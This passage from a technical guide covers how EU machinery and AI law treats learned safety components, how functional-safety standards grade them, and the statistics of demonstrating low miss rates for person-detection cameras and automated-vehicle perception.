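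The choice of reading matters most for detectors built into a machine. A frozen person detector sold separately falls under Part B even on the narrow reading. Part B has no matching entry for machines with a built-in detector, so a machine that appears nowhere else in Annex I might not need third-party assessment. It would then also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation may settle the question, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports on its page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that four chapters were available in November 2026, but that the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions. Until the group fully approves that draft, manufacturers would be prudent to follow the broad reading for anything that protects people.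 The extra work is limited, because the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confine the assessment of a machine with a built-in system to that system.

### How Regulation 2026/1744 moved the AI requirements

The AI Act originally listed machinery in Section A of its Annex I, so a learned safety component would have had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, as well as machinery law. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B, which already covered motor vehicles. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in that section, including the rule that determines which systems are high-risk.

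In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and robustness, as well as its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

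Until machinery law has its own standards, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI if it complies with the relevant AI Act standards. This helps only once those standards exist, and the EU gave their delay as a reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

Guidance from before July 2026 may be out of date. Under one of the notified bodies' sheets, for example, machinery assessors check high-risk systems directly against the AI Act, because machinery was then listed in Section A.

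### What Article 15 asks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life cycle. The provider must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside it or in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. The cybersecurity part covers tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

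Article 15 sets no accuracy threshold. The instructions for the robot-cell camera in the earlier example could state that it is "98.2% accurate" even though it misses four out of five people in low sun. A useful statement would give the miss rate for each lighting condition. The word "consistently" is also open to interpretation. The reference to the life cycle most naturally suggests stable performance over time and across software versions, but manufacturers would have to decide for themselves whether two runs on the same image may differ.

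Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, but the delegated acts must reflect it, among other requirements. A machine now in development may still be on sale in August 2028, and its manufacturer can already collect the evidence that the article requires.

### Do workers lose protection?

The European Trade Union Confederation argues in Social Europe that the change leaves a gap. Its example is a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. The confederation says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's specific duties, such as those on data governance, and that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will transfer them. In its view, standards cannot fill the gap because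 they cannot create legal duties and only explain how to meet them.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, replies that the aim is to reorganise the duties and that the existing safety requirements still apply in full. It acknowledges that the result depends on the delegated acts. The UK memorandum says relatively few machines currently seem likely to meet the high-risk test.

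The dates weaken the unions' claim of an immediate loss. The same Regulation postponed the high-risk duties for all products under Annex I to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had no such duties before then even if it had stayed in Section A. The move to Section B delays protection further only if the Commission misses its deadline. Machinery would then have only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving systems, whereas under Section A the AI Act's fuller requirements would have started automatically. The unions' request for a timetable with milestones is therefore reasonable.

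The forklift also shows why the meaning of "self-evolving" matters to workers. Forklifts are not on the Annex I list. On the narrow reading, a frozen braking network built into one would not need a notified body and would not be high-risk, even though its purpose is to protect people. The Machinery Regulation requires certain self-evolving machines to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But this duty depends on the same disputed term, and the records serve only to answer requests from national authorities, so a safety representative could not use this rule to obtain them.

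### How engineers grade safety functions

The law requires safe control systems but does not say how reliable each safety function must be. Engineers usually take that requirement from one of two standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems and grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (strictest). ISO 13849 applies to machinery and uses performance levels (PL) from a to e (strictest).

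Under ISO 13849, designers choose the required level based on severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, which are much the same factors as in ISO 26262. If a robot could crush someone who has no time to step away, the stopping function needs level d when people rarely enter the robot's area and level e when they enter often.

Each grade corresponds to a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures:

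| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

At the upper limit for PL d, a function fails dangerously once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. These ranges apply to functions that a machine needs often or continuously. For functions needed no more than once a year, such as many emergency shutdowns in process plants, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand instead.

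The hourly ranges concern random hardware failures. Relays and sensors break unpredictably, but engineers can estimate a failure rate by observing thousands of identical parts, then calculate how much a second channel or an automatic self-test would help. Software doesn't wear out. If it contains a mistake, it fails whenever the circumstances that expose the mistake arise. Both standards therefore control how people develop software. They call for a written specification, reviews, disciplined coding and tests, with stricter demands at higher grades.

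A learned component fits this scheme badly. Its errors are systematic, like those of software, but reviewers have no complete specification to check it against. An article in DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German accident insurers, concludes that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems, partly because tiny changes in conditions can affect how these systems behave.

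A buyer should therefore ask what a claim such as "PL d camera" covers. It may apply only to the camera's electronics and not to the network. If people enter a robot's area ten times an hour and the network completely misses 1% of them, there are 0.1 dangerous misses per hour, which is 100,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The standard's hardware calculation does not count these misses, even though they expose workers in the cell to danger.

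### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that acknowledges the missing specification, helps engineers decide how far they can rely on existing standards. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling AI-based safety functions. The report classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify the technology.

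The usage level describes the role:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A camera network stops the robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make decisions automatically | A network warns a technician that the safety camera's lens looks dirty |
| B1, B2 | A development tool only, with the same distinction about automatic decisions | A tool proposes code for the safety controller |
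| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An arm policy moves erratically and keeps triggering the safety controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and separate enough to have no effect on it | A scratch detector runs on its own computer |

A policy that controls a robot arm behind a conventional safety system can be at level C or D. The difference matters because the safety controller has to work every time the policy makes a dangerous movement, and a policy that triggers it fifty times a day gives it far more chances to fail than one that triggers it once a year. To claim level D, the designer has to show that the policy cannot overload or interfere with the safety system.

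The technology class describes how well engineers can verify the AI. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. A small model whose few parameters an engineer can inspect one by one might qualify. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A deep network for detecting people belongs in Class II at best, and its developers have to justify even that with evidence about its data, testing and monitoring. Because it is also at level A1, it is the most demanding of the three factory components.

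TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot comply with it as it can with ISO 13849. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025, is intended to fill this gap with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. A contract that refers to it should name the part and the publication stage, since clauses can change before publication.

The basic standard for machinery risk assessment, ISO 12100, is changing too. IBF Solutions reports that the draft of its new European edition includes material on machine learning from a 2021 technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5, and covers unintended self-developing behaviour.

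### ISO 10218 for robots

ISO 10218:2025 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with grippers, conveyors, sensors and fences into a working cell. This division suits learned components because an integrator often adds the camera or the policy without the robot manufacturer's knowledge.

The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition. It states the functional safety requirements more explicitly, adds cybersecurity, and incorporates the earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, including rules on the distance between them. It also treats collaboration as a property of the application, so a robot arm with low force limits is still unsafe for shared work if the integrator fits it with a knife.

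Designers grade the robot's safety functions with ISO 13849 or its electrical counterpart, IEC 62061. This works well for the arm policy behind a conventional safety system, because the graded functions (the speed limit, zone limit and protective stop) contain no learned components. If the integrator replaces the light curtain with a camera that relies on a learned model, that model becomes part of a graded function, and ISO 13849 is difficult to apply to learned software.

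### The United States

The US has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, and no federal authority approves an industrial robot before sale. OSHA has no specific standard for industrial robots or learned components in machines. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating machines from their power supply during maintenance. It also relies on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Some states run their own occupational safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

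Consensus standards supply the technical detail. The US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218, and the ANSI B11 series covers other machinery. These standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them binding. But OSHA can use them as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it, so an employer who ignores them has a weaker defence after an accident.

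An EU manufacturer of person-detection cameras may need a notified body's approval before the first sale. In the US, the employer answers to OSHA for the cell, possibly only after an inspection or an injury, and may know little about the camera's training data. A US buyer should therefore use the purchase contract to require the supplier to disclose the camera's miss rates, tested conditions and permitted uses.

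## Writing a requirement and working out how much testing it needs

Vehicle and machinery rules largely let the manufacturer decide how often a learned component may fail. The manufacturer can derive a maximum failure rate by starting with the hazard and working towards the component. ISO/PAS 8800 describes this derivation for road vehicles, and the same approach works in a factory.

### From the hazard to a limit

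For the person-detection camera at the robot cell, the steps might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | At the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The moving arm strikes someone who has walked into the cell |
| Operating conditions | One or two people in work clothing, upright or kneeling; indoor lighting on; loading door open or shut |
| Triggering conditions | Low sun through the door, steam, dust on the lens, a silver heat-protection suit |
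| System requirement | The arm stops before anyone can reach it |
| Component requirement | The camera system sends a stop signal within 0.3 seconds of a person crossing a boundary on the floor |
| Metric | Entries without a stop signal in time, as a share of all entries |
| Acceptance limit | 1 in 10 million |

The list of triggering conditions will never be complete, so the manufacturer should record how people searched for them, for example by visiting the cell at different hours, reviewing false stops and asking the cleaners what they have seen.

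Stopping distance links the system requirement to the component requirement. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the camera system takes 0.3 seconds to respond, and the arm takes another 0.7 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.6 metres before the arm is still. The boundary must be at least that far from the arm's reach, so a slower network would need a larger cell.

Counting missed frames instead of missed entries would be misleading. At ten frames per second, a network that misses every tenth frame will detect the person in the next one, and the robot still stops in time. A network that misses one frame in a thousand is more dangerous if its misses come in runs of ten, because a person can then walk unseen for a second. Counting entries doesn't cover someone who is already kneeling behind a pallet when the robot restarts, so that hazard needs its own limit.

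The acceptance limit comes from the risk assessment. Suppose it tolerates one dangerous miss per million hours, which is also the upper limit of the hardware failure range for PL d. A million hours at ten entries an hour contain 10 million entries, so the camera may miss 1 in 10 million. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, give the general conversion:

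p = −ln(1 − P) / (K · t)

Here P is the tolerated probability of at least one failure in t hours, K is the number of inputs per hour, and p is the permitted failure probability per input. With P = 10⁻⁶, K = 10 and t = 1, p is 10⁻⁷.

This calculation treats every miss as dangerous. If the arm stands still half the time, only half of the misses are dangerous, and the manufacturer could double the permitted rate. But the limit would then depend on the production schedule, and a busier line could exceed it even if the camera hadn't changed.

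### Why an average needs separate limits beside it

Suppose the camera misses exactly 1 in 10 million people in ordinary light, but 1% of entries happen in low sun, where its miss rate is 100 times higher. The overall miss rate, as a multiple of the limit, is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

The rare condition almost doubles the number of dangerous misses, and half of them now occur in 1% of the entries. The manufacturer could bring the average back to the limit by halving both miss rates, but the average would then triple if the sunlit share of entries rose from 1% to 5%.

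An average also hides differences in risk between people. Someone who unloads lorries on the early shift and makes half of her entries in low sun faces about 25 times the average risk per entry.

Separate limits deal with both problems. If the manufacturer allots half of the permitted misses to low sun, the camera may miss about 1 in 200,000 people in that light and 1 in 20 million in other light. The more dangerous condition gets the laxer limit because it occurs so rarely. That limit is valid only while the sunlit share stays at 1%, so the requirement has to state that share and someone has to check it. If 1 in 200,000 is too great a risk for the early shift, the manufacturer can set a stricter limit or tell the operator to keep the door shut.

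### A vague requirement and a testable one

"The camera shall be robust to weather" sounds like a requirement, but a poor camera can pass if the tester picks a cloudy day. A testable version for low sun might read:

"When a person crosses the boundary while sunlight through the loading door puts up to 40,000 lux on the lens, the camera system must send a stop signal within 0.3 seconds. It may fail to do so in at most 1 of 200,000 such entries. Tests must demonstrate this with 95% confidence on entries that the developers did not use for training. Above 40,000 lux, the robot must stop."

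Because the range is stated in lux, a tester can reproduce the condition with a lamp. The worst permitted condition is 40,000 lux, and the requirement specifies what happens beyond it, so the designer knows the cell needs a light sensor as well as a camera. The confidence level determines how many entries the tester has to collect. A robotaxi's miss-rate limit for rain needs the same detail, such as a distance of 60 metres, rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and speeds of up to 50 km/h.

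In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use the term "operational slice" for the conditions to which a reliability claim applies. Their example combines urban roads, daytime, dry weather, junctions with traffic lights, a speed of 10 to 15 metres per second and one software version. The camera's requirement should also name the software version.

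### How many entries without a miss

The simplest test is to collect entries and accept the camera if it misses nobody. Let p be the miss rate per entry. If entries are independent, the camera gets through one entry without a miss with probability 1 − p, and through n entries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C must make n large enough that a camera at the limit would have a probability of only 1 − C of passing by luck:

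(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence n is roughly 3/p. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, the camera needs about 30 million entries without a miss. At ten entries an hour, one cell would have to run day and night for about 340 years.

Testing the separate limits takes longer still, because each condition now has only half of the permitted misses. Low sun requires about 600,000 sunlit entries, which occur once every ten hours, and ordinary light requires about 59 million entries. Either test would take one cell about 680 years. Testers can shorten the wait for low sun by staging sunlit entries with a lamp and volunteers. They also need to watch the number of separate tests, because a camera whose miss rate was right at the limit in each of ten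 conditions would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of the ten tests by luck.

A lower confidence level makes the test shorter. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, 7 million entries would be enough, while 99% would require 46 million. The 95% figure means that a camera with a miss rate at or above the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time, not that the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

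A camera that meets the requirement can still fail the test. One that misses half as many people as the limit allows has a 22% chance of getting through 30 million entries without a miss, and one that misses a tenth as many has a 74% chance. The tester can allow one miss, but must then collect about 47 million entries. The tester must choose this rule before starting, because extending a failed test until it passes makes the stated confidence too high.

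The camera gives no error signal when it misses an entry, so the test needs an independent record of entries, such as one from a pressure mat at the boundary. In a car, false alarms are also hard to count. If a safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, but warn that the answer depends on the simulation model.

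### The same calculation for cars and aircraft

*Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), also applied the zero-failure formula to automated vehicles, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

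Kalra and Paddock call this a theoretical lower bound, since real vehicles will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. If automated vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

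Showing that a car matches the human rate takes far fewer test miles for more frequent events. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the zero-failure formula a car would need about 4 million miles without an injury to match that rate. An approver should not substitute this for evidence about deaths, because a car that drives gently in city traffic but fails to detect pedestrians on fast, dark roads could have a low injury rate and a high death rate.

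A larger fleet shortens the test but doesn't reduce the number of miles required. A fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in about 46 days. But 10,000 cars on public roads are effectively a commercial service, so the evidence they produce, such as Waymo's crash record, comes too late to inform the decision to approve that service.

Aircraft software has to meet stricter targets. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and call rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate. The camera's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour is therefore only moderate, yet testing it requires centuries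 of operation at one cell.

They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Some learned components in process plants might qualify. For a camera, however, accelerated testing with recordings or simulated images counts only if these are as varied as real entries.

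The software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that when the required reliability is extremely high, no feasible period of failure-free operation can provide enough confidence by itself. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Even the upper limit for SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, would take about 34,000 years to demonstrate on one system by the zero-failure formula.

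### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure formula leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include it by starting with a prior distribution (a statement of how plausible each possible failure rate is) and updating it with the test results. The choice of prior matters greatly when failures are rare. An assessor who initially treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and then sees 3 million entries without a miss, should see only an even chance that the next 3 million will also have none.

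Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a convenient one adds assumptions that nobody has defended. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only partial beliefs. The assessor states a confidence θ that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, this worst case puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest at, or only just above, the limit p. After n trials, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

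θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows how much failure-free operation is needed for 95% confidence if the goal is 100 times stricter than the limit. For cars, the limit is the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Zhao and colleagues calculated the first and last figures for cars, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Entries for the camera | Miles for cars |
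|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 million | 69 million |
| 50% | 30 million | 273 million |
| 10% | 52 million | 476 million |

With 50% prior confidence, the method gives almost the same answer as the zero-failure formula. It shortens the test only if the assessor already has good reason to believe the system is far better than required. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such reasons could come from simulation, experience with similar systems, or simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify conventionally.

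This makes 90% prior confidence hard to defend for a camera whose only safeguard is a network. An approver could ask how many comparable cameras were tested, and how many turned out to be 100 times better than required. Without such a track record, the Bayesian calculation doesn't reduce the testing needed. It is more useful for a robotaxi with a separate, simple braking system, because verifying that system can justify the prior confidence. In either case, no amount of failure-free operation will support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about any stricter level.

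A single failure can undo much of the gain, and poor records can lead an assessor to underestimate the loss. Salako and Muhammad analysed a vehicle's safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Until a failure occurred, recording the type of failure made no difference. After one failure, an analysis that ignored the type required far less additional operation than one that included it, about a thousandth as much at one point in their comparison. If the assessor's prior beliefs also allowed that one type of failure might never occur, no amount of further operation could restore 95% confidence. Their scenario involves hundreds of billions of classifications, so the exact figures matter less than the consequence for record-keeping. A robot cell's log should record whether each failure was a false stop or a miss, along with the lighting and the software version.

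### When entries are not independent

All these numbers assume that each entry is an independent trial. At a real cell, the same few workers follow the same path in the same clothes, perhaps 20 times in a morning under the same light. If the camera finds a worker the first time, it will probably find her the other 19 times too. In the extreme case, where all 20 entries have the same result, they count as one trial. The test would then need 30 million groups of 20 entries, which would take about 6,800 years at one cell.

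A hundred cells would shorten this only if they differed in relevant ways. If all of them were in windowless halls, they would provide no evidence about the effects of low sun, however many entries they recorded.

Statisticians can build the doubt about independence into the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. The assessor also states how likely successive runs are to depend on each other. Salako and Muhammad tried a similar model for a classifier with a limit of one failure in 100 classifications. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. Once the assessor allowed some doubt about independence, additional failure-free operation at first raised confidence that the classifier met the limit but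 eventually lowered it towards zero, because a very long period without failures may show only that conditions stayed easy.

A practical response is to count different situations instead of entries. The test plan can limit how many entries come from any one worker, hour or cell, and report the number of different workers, days and lighting conditions beside the total number of entries.

### New conditions and new software

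The formula also assumes that p stays the same during and after the test. This assumption fails if the cell moves to a brighter hall or the manufacturer retrains the network. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the environment.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence carries over from one setting to another. In their example, a company has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to make the same claim about another. If it were certain that the second city was no more dangerous, it would need no further miles. At 99% certainty it would need about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice the first city's mileage because the company had strong prior confidence about the first city but is only 80% sure that the second is no more dangerous. By the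 same formula, a camera that has passed 7.5 million entries in one cell would need about 2 million more in another at 99% certainty, and about 19 million at 80%.

The same calculation applies to a new software version, but the 99% may be harder to justify because retraining can improve average performance while making it worse in some conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every version needs some road testing of its own.

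Frequent updates make it hard to show that the requirement is met under the strict view. If the manufacturer releases a new version of the camera software every three months, one cell records about 22,000 entries per version. If the system misses none of them, the data support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 7,300, which is more than 1,000 times too high. With a hundred cells, the limit would still be about 14 times too high.

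Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from a trend of improvement instead, using data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aircraft target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that extrapolate from how often human drivers take over from automated vehicles, though they consider such trends useful for planning a test programme.

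### What a second sensor adds

A manufacturer that can't run enough tests to demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 10 million may add a second sensor, so that either sensor can stop the robot. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 3,162 entries. If their misses are independent, both miss the same entry about once in 3,162 × 3,162 entries, or 10 million. Demonstrating a miss rate of 1 in 3,162 takes only about 9,500 entries without a miss, or 40 days at one cell.

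This saving depends entirely on independence. The probability that both sensors miss is

P(both) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If the second sensor misses 1% of the people the first one misses, the joint rate is about 1 in 316,000, which is 32 times the limit. Proving independence by testing would take as many entries as testing a single camera to the full limit. To show that the second sensor misses no more than 1 in 3,162 of the people the first one misses, testers would need about 9,500 misses by the first sensor, which would take 30 million entries to collect.

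Sensors usually fail together because the same conditions affect them. Suppose two cameras miss people only in low sun, which accounts for 1% of entries. If each camera misses 1 in 3,162 people on average, it misses about 1 in 32 in low sun. Even if the cameras fail independently in that light, both miss about 1 in 1,000 low-sun entries, or 1 in 100,000 of all entries, which is 100 times the limit. Replacing one camera with a radar sensor that misses 1 in 3,162 people in any light would bring the rate at which both sensors miss back to 1 in 10 million. The second sensor should therefore have different triggering conditions from the first, even if its average miss rate is no better.

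Conventional software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli's example is a system that runs three separately written programs and takes a majority vote once a second. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0 to about 1 in 100. In another example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and testers see no joint failure in 100 years. They might conclude that joint failures occur about once in 10¹⁰ hours, but the true rate could be 1,000 times higher.

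Experiments give little support for assuming that separately written programs fail independently. In a study that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. There is even less reason to expect networks that share training data to fail independently.

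A more realistic plan is to claim only what tests can show for the camera and assign the rest to a conventional device. Testers can demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 varied entries, or 125 days at one cell. Adding a pressure mat that misses at most 1 person in 1,000 would bring the combined miss rate to 1 in 10 million, if the two fail independently. The argument for independence is based on how the devices work, since low sun doesn't affect a mat. Engineers still have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or stop relay.

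## Testing vehicle perception with degraded inputs and checking its consistency

Testers need cases in fog to check a miss-rate limit for fog, but they cannot schedule the weather. They therefore take recordings from clear weather, add synthetic fog, noise or glare, and measure how much worse the vehicle's perception becomes. This gives them thousands of repeatable cases, but the results apply only partly to real weather.

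### From a triggering condition to a late stop

For pedestrian detection in a robotaxi, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose triggering conditions from the hazard analysis, such as fog, spray, low sun and a dirty lens.
2. Set severity levels in physical units, for example visibility of 500, 200, 100 and 50 metres. At least one level should lie outside the operational design domain, to show how abruptly performance falls beyond the boundary.
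3. Apply every level to the same clear recordings and to all sensors at once, because fog that dims the camera image but leaves the lidar untouched doesn't exist. Add real recordings of the same conditions where they are available.
4. Measure the loss separately for each condition and level.
5. Work out what the loss does to the vehicle's behaviour.

Comparing detection range with stopping distance can change whether a perception system is judged safe. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop. If fog cuts the distance at which the car first detects a pedestrian from 60 metres to 30, the car still stops in time. If fog cuts it to 20 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

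### A worked example with a driving model

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tests how degraded images affect a vehicle's planned path. The two researchers work at NVIDIA and tested the company's Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a sentence explaining it. They ran 1,996 recorded scenarios under eight degradations. They measured path error as the average distance between the 64 planned points and the points where the recorded vehicle drove.

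| Camera images | Path error | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Dense fog (about 100 m) | 2.09 m | 33.8% |
| Darkened to 40% brightness | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% |
| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% |
| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% |

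Average errors barely changed, but the effect of noise varied by driving situation. Under the heaviest noise, the error grew by 0.34 metres when the car was following another vehicle and by only 0.14 metres when it was passing one. The model had been most accurate in the following situation with clean images, so accuracy on clean images would have been a poor guide to where the model was fragile.

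Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the four noise levels and suggest using its slope, 0.0048 metres per unit of noise, to assess deployment risk. Between noise strengths 50 and 70, however, the error rose by about 0.007 metres per unit, so extending the line to stronger noise would probably underestimate the error.

They also report that 70.6% of paths moved by more than 5 metres under the heaviest noise, which they consider enough to cross several lanes. But their formula combines the shifts of all 64 points, so a shift of 0.63 metres at every point is enough to reach 5 metres. The 70.6% result is therefore evidence that many plans changed, but not that cars would leave their lanes.

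A model's plan can change without getting worse. The comparison path comes from the original drive, before anyone added fog, so a model that sensibly slowed down in synthetic fog would score badly. The test also didn't feed the model's movements back into the next image, so it can't measure collision rates. Measuring them requires closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions affect what its sensors receive next.

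### How corruption tests reached driving

Synthetic corruption tests began with photographs of single objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a damaged version of a standard photo collection. It has 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five severities, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes. The score for a corruption c adds up a network's error rates E over the severities s and divides the sum by that of an older network, AlexNet:

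CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

A network can improve this score by making fewer errors on all images, damaged or not. To isolate the effect of the damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which first subtracts the errors on clean images. They found negligible differences in the relative score between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks.

An approver needs to know both how much a detector's performance drops in degraded conditions and its absolute error rate. If one detector's miss rate rises from 2% to 6% in fog and another's rises from 10% to 12%, the second degrades less but still has the higher miss rate with or without fog.

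*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. It warns against using the test corruptions in training, since the aim is to measure robustness to corruptions the network was not trained on. A carmaker could follow this rule by having a separate team choose the corruptions for acceptance tests.

Driving systems must also estimate how far away objects are, and they often combine several sensors. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) therefore extended the method to three driving datasets, creating KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Its 27 corruption types, at five severities, include motion effects and misalignment between sensors. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested camera systems that merge several views into one map seen from above. Its eight corruptions include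 fog, snow, a failed camera and lost frames. A later edition, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covered 33 models and found that those that scored better on clean data generally also scored better on corrupted data.

For lidar, *Robo3D* (2023) applied eight corruptions at three severities to four datasets, one corruption at a time, which makes 24 tests per dataset. Real weather often combines conditions, such as snow at dusk with a dirty lens, but testing every pair at every combination of severities would take 252 more tests per dataset. Engineers can keep the number manageable by testing only the pairs that occur together in the operational design domain.

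### Results when several sensors work together

Fog, rain and snow weaken the light returning to lidar, scatter some of it back as clutter and leave fewer points on real objects, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026). Fog barely affects radar, but radar gives a coarser picture.

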